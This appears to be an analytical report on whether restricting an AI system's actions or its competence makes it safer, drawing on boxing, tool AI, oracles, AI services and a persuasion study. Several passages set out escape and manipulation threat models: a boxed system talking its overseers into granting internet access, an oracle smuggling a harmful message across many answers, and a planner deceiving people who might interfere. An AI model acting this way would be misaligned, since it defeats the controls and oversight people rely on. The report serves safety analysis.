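# Limiting an AI system's actions or limiting its competence: which makes it safer?

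## What is being limited in each case?

An AI system built on a language model consists of the model, which takes in text and produces text, and the software around it, which turns that text into a message on a screen, a web search or a payment. Developers can try to reduce the harm the system does by working on either part. They can restrict its actions by withholding tools, permissions and network connections, or restrict its competence by keeping some knowledge or skill out of the model. Researchers disagree about how much restricting actions helps once a model writes text and runs code well, and the disagreement is hard to follow because the terms for the two kinds of restriction overlap.

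### One model in three settings

The same language model can be installed in three ways. In the text-only setting, it receives a question and its answer appears on a screen. In the five-tool setting, it works at a company's support desk and can call five tools: search the manual, look up an order, read a customer's record, draft a reply, and issue a refund up to a fixed sum. The surrounding software rejects any other call. In the command-line setting, the model can run any command in a terminal on a computer with internet access.

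The model is the same in all three settings, so if it knows how to write a program that erases a customer database, it knows this in each of them. In the text-only setting, it can print the program, but nothing happens to the database unless a person runs it. In the five-tool setting, it can't run the program itself, and the direct damage it can do is limited to issuing bad refunds, writing misleading drafts and opening records it has no reason to open. With the command line, it can run the program, read the error message and try again. It can still erase the database only if the computer can connect to it and the model has, or finds, a password that the database accepts.

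*CrabOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that people and AI agents share, describes the same contrast from an engineer's perspective. When developers package functions as tools, an agent can use only the functions they chose in advance, even if the computer has others. A person at a terminal can use nearly all of them. *CrabOS* objects to packaged tools because they make the agent less efficient. Its proposal would still restrict access by sending both people and agents through one auditable entry point, where the operating system identifies the caller and enforces its policy on each call.

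### The basic terms

The *action space* is the set of outputs and operations available to a system, such as text replies, named tools or a command line. The number of entries is a poor measure of its size, because one entry can allow many actions. A command line, for example, lets a system run code, which is a *general-purpose action*, meaning a single permitted operation from which the system can build very many others. A developer who removes five tools and adds a code interpreter shortens the list but usually widens what the system can bring about.

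An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity in the environment through which a system can affect the world. This usage follows *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research about what inspectors of AI systems should examine. Its standard example is internet access. It also lists monitors "and the people looking at them" among the interfaces that can receive a system's output, so the reader is an affordance in the text-only setting too.

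Many of the most important affordances lie outside the model and its software. These *environment-side resources* are mainly credentials, network access, money and computing time. A *credential* is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on another system. Engineers call outgoing network traffic *egress*. They often run a model's code in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, programs and networks the code can reach.

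A *permission* is an authorisation to use an affordance in a certain way. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a later Apollo report for policymakers, gives the example of a system that can open a social media site and read the posts but lacks permission to publish any. A system may also have permission to publish but no connection to the site, in which case it can't use the permission. Under the security rule of *least privilege*, a program should get only the access its task needs.

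*Competence* is what a system could achieve with given means, while *propensity* is what it tends to do in practice. A language model that refuses a harmful request may still be able to fulfil it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 usually declined to write offensive material but complied when users found the right wording (a "jailbreak"), so it already had the ability. One success in any setting proves that a system can do something, but establishing what it tends to do requires a representative sample of settings, which is much harder to assemble. Repeated failures never quite prove that an ability is missing, since another prompt might have drawn it out.

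Most of the AI safety literature uses "capability" for what this report calls competence, which is confusing because in computer security the word has long meant an unforgeable token that a program must hold in order to use an object such as a file. *AgentBound* (2025), a paper on restricting the tool servers that AI agents connect to, uses the word in a related sense. The "capabilities" it lists include reading and deleting files, opening network connections and executing operating-system commands. An engineer who removes a capability in that sense withdraws a permission without changing the model's skill, whereas a safety researcher who speaks of removing a capability usually means that the model has become worse at something.

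### Three notions of capability

Sharkey and colleagues start from the effects an AI system has on the world and trace the causes backwards. The effects come from the system's behaviours, meaning the outputs it produces and the contexts in which it produces them. Behaviours depend on the system's capabilities and propensities and on the affordances available to it. Capabilities and propensities depend on what they call mechanistic structure (the algorithms that the trained network implements, together with its prompts and any database it draws on). That structure is a product of learning, which depends on the training data and on the amount of computation, adjusted for how efficiently the training methods use it. Decisions about security, deployment and the design of training come earlier in the chain, and the institutions and rules under which people make those decisions come earlier still.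 Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a shorter list for much the same purpose: what a system can do, which actions it may take, who uses it, and what safeguards surround it.

Withholding a tool changes the system's affordances, which are one step before behaviour in this chain. Removing a subject from the training data intervenes several steps earlier and affects what the system will be able to do wherever anyone installs it.

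The framework then divides capabilities into three kinds. A system's *absolute* capabilities are all the behaviours it could exhibit under any hypothetical set of affordances. Its *contextual* capabilities are those it could exhibit with the affordances it has now. Its *reachable* capabilities are its contextual ones plus those it would have with further affordances it could eventually obtain.

B(A) is the set of behaviours that a system could exhibit with a set of affordances A, and A₀ is the set of affordances it has now.

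- Contextual capabilities: B(A₀).
- Reachable capabilities: B(A₀), together with B(A) for every A that the system could bring about starting from A₀.
- Absolute capabilities: B(A) for every possible A, taken together.

Each set contains the one before it. Removing a tool changes A₀ but not the function B, whereas training changes B.

The paper's examples show how the three kinds of capability differ. A trained chatbot that is in storage and not loaded onto any computer has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the contextual or reachable capability. A system that could browse the web but has no connection lacks browsing as a contextual capability. The example of a reachable capability is arithmetic. A model such as GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator there and get the sum right.

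E-mail is a more useful example for safety. Stix and colleagues observe that a system without access to the infrastructure for sending e-mail cannot use its ability to communicate that way, however well it writes. That is true of its contextual capabilities, but whether it can reach e-mail depends on what else it has. For instance, in another of their examples, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own level of access. The table shows one model, which knows how to send a message, in four situations.

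| What the model has | Can it send mail now? | Could it come to send mail? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text replies only | No | Only if a person sends the message or gives it an account |
| A web browser that can fill in forms, but no mail account | No | Yes, if some provider lets it register |
| A mail account with permission to read only | No | Only if it can change the permission or find another account |
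| A mail account with permission to send | Yes | Yes |

In all four rows, sending mail is among the system's absolute capabilities. A developer who read only the middle column would wrongly rate the first three situations as equally safe, because they would overlook the browser. Stix and colleagues therefore advise considering every action an affordance could enable before granting it. A system can also gain affordances that nobody meant to grant. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* separates deployment audits, which check for excessive affordances granted on purpose, from security audits, which check for those made available by accident.

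Absolute capabilities and affordances can vary independently. During ordinary training on a fixed body of text, a model only predicts that text, so its contextual and reachable capabilities stay small while its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that this independence lasts. A highly capable system is a more attractive target for thieves and may be better able to copy itself out of the developer's computers, so high competence may bring extra affordances.

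### Boxing and stunting

The distinction between limiting an AI system's actions and limiting its competence predates tool-using language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on how people might control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. *Boxing* confines the system so that it can affect the outside world "only through some restricted preapproved channel" (quoted in *Superintelligence Safety*, 2019). *Stunting* limits the system's cognitive faculties or the information it gets.

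John Danaher, in his account of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains the difference using a simple model of an AI as a sensor, a processor and an actuator. Boxing limits the sensor and the actuator. It can be physical, as when builders leave out robotic arms and surround the machine with a metal cage that blocks radio signals, or informational, as when the machine can only answer typed questions with "yes" or "no". Stunting mostly limits the processor, through slow hardware or a small memory.

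Bostrom was doubtful about both boxing and stunting. A box needs people to run it, and a clever machine might trick them into letting it out. Stunting is hard to get right, because too much leaves an ordinary dull program and too little leaves a system that can overcome its handicap. Restricting a system to data on one narrow subject, such as the chemistry of peptides, may limit it less than it seems to, since a sufficiently intelligent system could infer much about the rest of the world from that data.

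Bostrom's term "capability control" can be confusing because it covers both boxing and stunting, so a boxed machine counts as under capability control even if its competence is untouched. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes the category as "limiting what an AI can do". The category also includes incentives, and tripwires that shut the system down when a test reveals danger. Bostrom contrasted these methods with "motivation selection", which, as *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) explains, means giving the system goals that serve human interests. In this report's terms, motivation selection is an attempt to shape propensity.

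These limits also overlap more than their names suggest. Danaher notes that limiting the data a system may process looks much like informational boxing. Language models show a similar overlap because they can pick up a skill from text in the prompt without further training. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that has no skill in cyberattacks but is given the manual for an attack tool in its prompt, so the system as a whole may now have the skill. Internet access therefore lets a model reach other computers and also read text that can make the system more competent. Competence stays the same across the three settings only if the model reads the same things in each.

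### The two views

Critics argue that a list of allowed actions is not a lasting safeguard, because a competent system that can write text or run code can achieve the effects of a prohibited action by other means. They say that what the system can do depends on its competence, its goals and outside resources such as credentials, network access and money.

Defenders of bounded interfaces hold that a narrow interface still matters, because a system's competence has effects only through the channels that people have opened. They argue that a roundabout route through persuasion or a stolen password is slower, less certain and easier to notice than a single permitted call. They draw on the idea of tool AI, a system that reports options and leaves a person to act, and on Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each deliver bounded results for their own task.

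Both sides can agree that a system without the database password is safer than the same system with it. They disagree about how far apart contextual and reachable capabilities are, and whether a restricted interface keeps them apart once the system is highly competent. Sharkey and colleagues describe a thought experiment that supports the critics. Suppose a dangerous system's only contact with the world is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. If it is competent enough, it may manipulate them into giving it internet access, in which case its reachable capabilities were large even while its contextual ones looked small.

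*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) responds to that kind of case. It argues that even if a superintelligent system could talk people into granting it control, a decisive transfer of control would still have to pass institutional and technical chokepoints, and persuading one person would not be enough to get past all of them. The paper calls restrictions on control the primary safety lever, which is close to the defenders' position, but it means control over critical infrastructure, which a critic of action lists could also want to restrict. It acknowledges one exception, which is that its levers cannot stop an agent that gets past the governance mechanisms before anyone mounts countermeasures and acts as soon as it has control.

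## Why was a narrow interface thought to make an AI system safe?

The boldest version of the case for narrow interfaces only requires that an AI system be unable to act on its own conclusions. It does not limit the system's competence or the length of its answers. One later version also limited the number of answers a system could give, and another limited what each system knew and could do.

### Tools that report and don't act

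In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the simple distinction between an agent and a tool. It assumed that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way, would be an agent pursuing a goal. Karnofsky thought it could just as well be a tool, and he described both as two-step programs.

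- A tool works out which action would score highest on some measure, using the data it already has. It then presents the result to a person, along with the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the winning action.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and nothing in the program would lead it to trick the driver. Karnofsky observed that programmers can separate calculating from executing in nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its top candidates with a score for each instead. If the same held for AGI, programmers could leave out the instruction to execute and still get the benefit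 of the calculation.

Some people had told him that a tool would need to gather information to score its options, and that gathering information is itself a kind of action. He answered that the tool would work with the data it had, perhaps with a few approved ways of fetching more, and would otherwise explain what further data would help and let people collect it.

Karnofsky's limits therefore apply to execution and data gathering. But half of his argument is about the system's goals, not its interface. He distinguished his tool from an *oracle*, a question-answering system that other writers pictured as a hostile agent trapped in a box. His tool had no goals, so he saw no reason to expect deception in what it displayed. Limiting a system to displaying text protects the reader only if the system has no goals of its own, because a system with goals could use the text to influence the reader.

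A year earlier, Karnofsky had put the idea to Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of the institute. In their jointly edited exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky sketched a two-line program that predicts what would follow from a hypothetical action, then prints the prediction. Tallinn replied that someone could turn this into an agent by connecting a trivial "master" program. In his example, the master program repeatedly queries the predictor to find which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

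Karnofsky agreed that the predictor would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain power than about a runaway program. Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone connects it to one, and he thought doing so was neither easy nor tempting. Connecting a language model to software that acts on its output has turned out to be easy. In the command-line setting, a loop passes the model's text to a terminal and returns the output to the model as new text. That loop is a master program in Tallinn's sense. The safety of a tool therefore depends on how people choose to build the software around it, and anyone with access to the model can build that software differently.

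Even without a master program, a person has to read the tool's plan and judge it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, doubted that this made a powerful planner safe, and so did Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*. Armstrong pointed out that the best plan for an ambitious goal would usually be a series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory, e-mailing a certain politician or typing a certain string of commands, rather than an instruction like "cure all diseases". Users can't foresee where such steps lead, so they depend on the tool's summary. Someone must define what makes a summary good, and Armstrong argued that getting this definition right is nearly the whole safety problem. If a good summary is one that people in the future will agree was good, then a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree would score well. Users can't choose the best summary just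 by reading them, because they don't know the plan behind each one.

Armstrong granted the tool one advantage over an agent. An agent could carry out a plan to kill a list of people one after another, but people following the same plan would stop after the first victim or two. The plan would therefore fail, so the tool would not rank it highly. But he feared that the highest-ranked plans would be ones that nobody wanted to stop until it was too late.

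Some readers of his post objected that he had assumed a tool that chooses its report for its effect on the reader, while Karnofsky's tool only reports which actions would score highest if someone took them. They seem right about the program Karnofsky described, but that leaves the other difficulty, that a reader may not understand an honest report. A driver can check a route against a map, but a thousand terminal commands are much harder to check, and they get harder as the tool's competence grows beyond the reader's.

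### Choosing from a short list of answers

Armstrong thought a tool only slightly safer than a free agent and preferred to study oracles. Five years later, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed one for the worst case. They assumed that the system had unlimited intelligence, that it got its highest possible reward for escaping, and that at least one answer it could give would eventually lead to its release. Such a system would always give that answer, even if it had no other way to escape. The builders' only remaining option is to make sure it can't give that answer.

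A *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose its reply from a list of answers that people have written and believe to be harmless. In the most extreme design, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the builders estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permit only shorter ones.

The number of possible replies limits how much information such a system can convey. In information theory, a choice among N replies carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A choice among 1,000 replies carries at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. A language model builds its replies from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A reply of 500 tokens, which fills most of a printed page, carries at most 500 × 16.6 ≈ 8,300 bits.

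| Form of reply | Possible replies | Most it can carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 32 messages | 32 | 5 bits |
| One of 1,000 options | 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| One token from 100,000 | 100,000 | about 16.6 bits |
| 500 such tokens | 10²⁵⁰⁰ | about 8,300 bits |

Most possible 500-token replies are gibberish, so real prose carries far less information than the maximum. The maximum still matters to anyone who wants to approve every possible reply in advance, because a person can read 1,000 short answers in an afternoon but could never read 10²⁵⁰⁰ replies.

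The limit applies to each reply, so the total information a system can convey rises with use. Over about 830 questions, a system that picks from 1,000 options could convey as much as one 500-token reply. It might spread a harmful message over many harmless-looking answers. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke require the reward to be *episodic*, meaning that the system gains only from its next answer.

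Using two oracles raises the same difficulty. Suppose the builders trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half comes from a list of 32 approved messages, but nobody has approved the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible combinations. The arrangement is safe if people can check the first half and settle the reward before they ask for the second, but that may be impossible with only half an answer.

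A narrow interface limits how much an AI system can help as well as how much harm it can do. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities. An oracle can pick the most promising of 1,000 research projects only if people have already thought of all 1,000. It can't propose another, explain its choice or write the code for an experiment. Builders who want more from it have to lengthen the list, which makes the list harder to vet.

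Armstrong and O'Rourke recover some of the value through the way the oracle is rewarded. For example, a funder choosing between research projects could fund both the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. They advise against asking questions whose answers can make themselves true, such as which share will rise, because investors may buy the share the oracle names and raise its price.

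The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure what is at stake, since "yes" carries one bit whether the question is about lunch or about launching a missile. Limiting the system to a short list of answers protects people from being persuaded by it, but does little for someone who has already decided to act on whatever it answers.

Builders can also stop an oracle from manipulating its readers without narrowing its channel. The second design in the paper, the *counterfactual oracle*, limits the incentive to manipulate and lets the oracle answer at any length. On rare occasions the builders hide its answer from everyone, and an automatic system rewards it according to what later happens. On all other occasions they shut it down without a reward before anyone reads the answer, so it has nothing to gain from manipulating readers. The design works only for questions that an automatic system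 can mark.

In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profits. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody read the prediction.

### Services built for one task

Karnofsky and Armstrong started from one very intelligent system and asked how people could use it safely. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, instead expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services. Together, these services could do any task, including building new services. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defined a service as an AI system that performs some task within limits on its results, its resources and the time it takes. A superintelligent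 translator would count as a service, even though it would need to know a great deal about the world.

Drexler expected such services to be safer mainly because abilities that a task doesn't need take up memory, training and computing time. Developers who optimise a system for the task, and take those resources into account, will leave such abilities out. He compared this with vehicle design, where a bus built to carry passengers won't set a speed record. Similarly, he expected that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path.

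The argument applies to tasks limited in space, time and scope, and it requires developers to penalise side effects and resource use. If they want a leaner system, they can set the penalty on computing above its real price. Drexler wrote that components optimised this hard "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". Even a perverse plan takes computation to devise, so a system with none to spare is less able to devise one.

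Drexler accepted that people might never understand how these systems work inside, but thought they could still know roughly what a system lacks. Information missing from its inputs, both in training and in use, will be missing from its outputs, except for what it can infer. Drexler thought inference had firm limits, since no system could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Bostrom's worry about the peptide data suggested that a system might infer more than Drexler expected. Drexler also expected a system to reliably lack skills far from its task, such as theorem proving in a vision system.

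He therefore argues that limiting what one component receives limits what the others can learn from it, because a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, even if the components exchange messages in an obscure code. Developers can also watch which services a component calls. A system that organises food production would reasonably call services for preparing and delivering food, but a request about synthesising neurotoxins should raise an alarm.

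Drexler listed six controls that developers can apply from outside, without understanding a system's internal workings.

| Control | What developers do | What it limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge metering | Choose what information the system receives | Scope of its information |
| Model distillation | Train a smaller model to reproduce what a larger one does | Amount of information it holds |
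| Checkpoint and restart | Return the system to a saved state | What it retains between tasks |
| Focused curricula | Train the system on material for one task | Competence |
| Specialist composition | Combine specialists to handle a complex task | Competence of each part |
| Optimisation as a constraint | Penalise spare abilities and resource use | Competence and resources |

None of the six is a list of allowed actions. Drexler said a simplified version of his model could "arbitrarily assume" systems with bounded goals and action spaces, but he wanted to explain how developers might arrive at such systems and what might go wrong on the way. A critic could accept nearly everything in the table while believing that what a system can do depends on its competence, goals and outside resources. In Drexler's account, the interface matters mostly because developers can use it to ration information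 and computing power and to observe what passes through.

He claimed only to have mitigated the problem of controlling AGI, not to have solved it. Services that can build any AI system can also build a dangerous agent, and he thought someone would probably build one unless others actively prevented it. He saw no sharp line between a safe service and an unsafe agent.

### Can narrow services do broad work?

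Ngo's main objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) was that a powerful service is hard to make safe by itself, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He gave his own essay as an example of work that is hard to divide among services. While writing it, he kept an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revised that impression as he went, and drew on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could hold that understanding while another did the writing.

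Developers could let the training process decide how to divide the work among the parts, but then people wouldn't know what each part was for. Ngo remarked that if "service" were defined loosely enough to include such parts, each lobe of the human brain would be a service too, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways.

Ngo also worried about the overseer, the service that combines the others by assigning them work. It needs broad knowledge of the world and has to follow plans over long periods. If it pursues a goal, it can use the other services to reach that goal, however carefully developers have bounded each one. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, so the argument again depends on how well the work can be divided.

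Ngo still agreed with much of the picture. He was sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He also thought a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

Shah doubted that the division would help. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained as a whole, from input to output, had outperformed more structured approaches. He expected services to arrive first because structured systems need less computing power. Once someone could build a unified agent, he expected it to outperform them at most tasks. He also questioned whether separating learning from competence was as reassuring as Drexler thought. Developers can stop training a system before they release it, but a system with external memory may keep learning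 or planning while people use it.

In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai described a service that only makes plans. If someone asks it to cure cancer, it could stay within its limits on time and computing power and still return a plan that causes human extinction and deceives anyone who might interfere. Shah replied that the deception would be part of the plan, not an aim of the service. He felt this made the problem easier to handle but admitted he couldn't really say why.

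A person who reads the plan might reject it, but Dai was imagining a builder in a hurry who removes the part that explains plans to people and sends the plans straight to a machine. This is the same problem as Tallinn's master program, and a bounded planner is no better protected against it than Karnofsky's tool was.

### General models in narrow roles

Developments in AI soon tested Drexler's prediction about off-task abilities. A month after his report, OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. Over the following years, developers turned from training a separate system for each task to adapting *foundation models*, large models trained on very broad material. A company that wants a translator can now instruct a model to translate, and the same model can also write programs, explain chemistry and plan journeys.

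Drexler had reasoned that each off-task ability would add to a service's cost. With a foundation model, the developer pays for the abilities once and many services share them. Keeping those abilities adds little to the cost of a service, and removing them takes work. Every service built on such a model therefore came with broad off-task competence, contrary to Drexler's prediction that it would be reliably absent.

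Drexler's argument still partly holds after training, because a smaller model costs less to run. A company that handles many requests for a simple task has reason to distil a specialist model from the general one. But Drexler also relied on diverse systems to check one another's work, and systems adapted from the same foundation model may share its faults.

In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. He still thought his general model fitted quite well. Developers were adapting foundation models to particular roles through further training and prompts, and he argued that general ability makes such specialisation easier. He described the resulting focus on a task as flawed but bounded.

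He conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought. One model could hold a very broad range of skills, which he thought significantly weakened, but did not defeat, his earlier argument that a unified agent would be needlessly complex. It also worried him that language models could readily play the part of a dangerous agent.

This reply makes a service's safety depend less on limited competence and more on propensity. In the 2019 argument, a translator was safe partly because it lacked the competence to do much else. A translator built on a foundation model may have that competence, and its developers keep it translating through training and prompts, which mostly shape propensity.

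The argument about boundaries is stronger for information that never entered the training data. The translator may know how attackers break into databases in general, but it doesn't know the password to a particular database unless someone has given it access to that password.

### Safe parts and unsafe combinations

Drexler warned in 2019 that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. A later proof concerns a simpler danger, which can arise without such behaviour. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, models an AI system as a set of capabilities (functions it can perform) and a set of rules under which some capabilities jointly make another available. The *closure* of a set A of capabilities, written cl(A), contains everything in A and everything added by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains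 no forbidden capability.

Spera's proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. Capability f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f.

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, so u₁ is safe alone.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so u₂ is safe alone.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so the two together are unsafe.

At a support desk, for example, u₁ might be reading customers' records and u₂ sending e-mail to any address. Neither alone is enough to leak the records by e-mail, but a system that can do both can send them to a stranger. A developer who tests each separately could approve both and still deploy an unsafe system.

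Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation isn't new. Security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges, and the two 5-bit oracles present much the same problem. The proof shows that a collection of Drexler's services isn't necessarily safe just because each service has passed its own test. It doesn't show that most collections are unsafe, or that nobody can test a collection as a whole.

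Spera also examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained this kind of joint dependency. This is evidence that tools often depend on one another in combination, but it doesn't measure how many combinations are dangerous. The same team processed both benchmarks, and Spera has a provisional patent on the method, so an independent replication would be useful.

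If a developer knows the rules, checking a particular combination is quick, because a computer can apply them until nothing new appears. Spera claims that it is much harder to decide whether a combination is a *minimal* unsafe one, meaning that removing any member makes it safe. This seems mistaken, because a computer can run the same quick check on the whole combination and then on what remains after removing each member in turn.

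Finding out what the rules are is harder, but a narrow interface helps. Five tools can be combined in only 26 ways, taking two or more at a time, so a developer can consider what each combination would allow. A developer who grants a command line can't draw up a comparable list, because the system can write new programs.

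## Why do critics say the interface was never the safeguard?

Critics of action lists base a general argument on the difference between a short list of tools and a command line. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An output has effects only through whatever acts on it, whether that is a person or a machine.
2. If a channel is general enough, a competent system can use it to bring about any effect that its surroundings allow.
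3. Text that people act on and code that computers run are both general enough, and a useful system will have at least one of them.
4. So a list of allowed actions doesn't bound what a useful, competent system can bring about.

The premise about outputs is almost true by definition. The exceptions are unusual, such as the radio waves a working processor emits, which can reveal something about its computation, but even these matter only if someone intercepts them.

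The premise is useful to critics because it lets them treat a reader and a terminal alike. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, described Karnofsky's tool as a program that takes input from a webcam and chooses what to output on a monitor by some criterion involving the monitor, the people looking at it and the rest of the world. Under that description, it is hard to see what makes the program a tool. The forum post *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* raises the same problem of how, at the level of the machine, a tool ordered to reach a goal differs from an agent with the same goal.

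### The search for a plan

Karnofsky's answer was that only the agent carries out the action it finds. In his exchange with Tallinn he also sketched how a program would find it. Let D be the data the program has, P(a, D) the outcome it predicts for an action a, and U the score that the user's request gives to an outcome. The program looks for

a* = the action a with the highest U(P(a, D)).

Yudkowsky thought most of the danger lay in finding a*, a step that tools and agents share. He expected that their insides "would look a lot more similar than the outsides".

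Karnofsky's sketch runs through every possible action, which no real program could do. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube as an example. A computer can work out exactly where any series of turns leads, yet computer scientists needed about 30 years to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A planner that could improve on results like that would have to do original research and write its own code. It would also return whichever good plan its search happened to reach, so the plan would depend on the search method as well as the request, in ways the user couldn't see.

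The user still has to judge the plan. Yudkowsky imagined a planner that names a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People can't check for themselves whether the protein will fold as the planner says. A laboratory worker who makes it anyway contributes only labor and some delay. The worker can refuse, but would find no reason to in the plan.

Developers could demand plans that people understand, but then they have to score the explanations, as with Armstrong's summaries. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost. A system scored on how accurate its readers' predictions turn out to be could produce that answer. If the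 score instead depends on how good the outcome is, the system could tell readers something false because it leads them to the outcome it rates highest.

Karnofsky replied under the post with a more exact proposal, based on AIXI, the researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, and a fixed routine with no goal of its own would print the policy and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe and only then act on it.

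Yudkowsky thought the word "optimal" in the first step hid the hardest part of the problem. AIXI can only score its own sense data, so nobody knows how to give it an aim in the outside world. Reporting a plan's effects is also hard, because every action has more consequences than anyone could read about, and the program has to identify the ones people care about. For example, a plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everyone's music. If the program had no information that people value music, it might leave this out of its report.

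Karnofsky replied that engineers routinely deal with such problems. He couldn't make sense of a dump of Google Maps's calculations, but the route display shows him what he needs. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was weak because Google Maps is much simpler than a mind. He pointed to the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, so its recommendations would be much harder for a person to explain.

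Yudkowsky also admitted that he had made little progress on saying precisely what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion. His argument therefore shows that approval can fail, but not how much it is worth. A chemist who can't predict how a protein will fold can still make a small amount and see how it folds. People can check a plan this way without understanding it, but only if it goes wrong slowly enough for someone to notice.

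### Text that people act on

Text would count as a general channel only if it could get readers to do more or less anything they are able to do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured a more modest ability, shifting opinions, and compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

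In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. They used six models from four companies and instructed them to persuade by giving information. All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research.

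| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to the control group. During the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last row compares these debaters only with AI in the same experiment. By that comparison, they trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching. No individual persuader reliably did better than the AI average.

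The fourth experiment tested whether people would also give money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

This is good evidence that a text-only system can affect the world through its readers, and that it can do so better than skilled people. It is much weaker evidence that text gives a system a general way to act through people. A shift of about 13 points on a 100-point scale is far from obedience. Nobody in the study asked participants to reveal a password, run a command or break a rule at work, and none of the participants had the job of resisting persuasion. The models were also instructed to persuade, so the results show how well they can do it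 but not whether they would try unprompted.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, most of them about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, they detected no effect on a new donation. This is reassuring about politics but less so about security, because a system needs to persuade someone only once to get a password.

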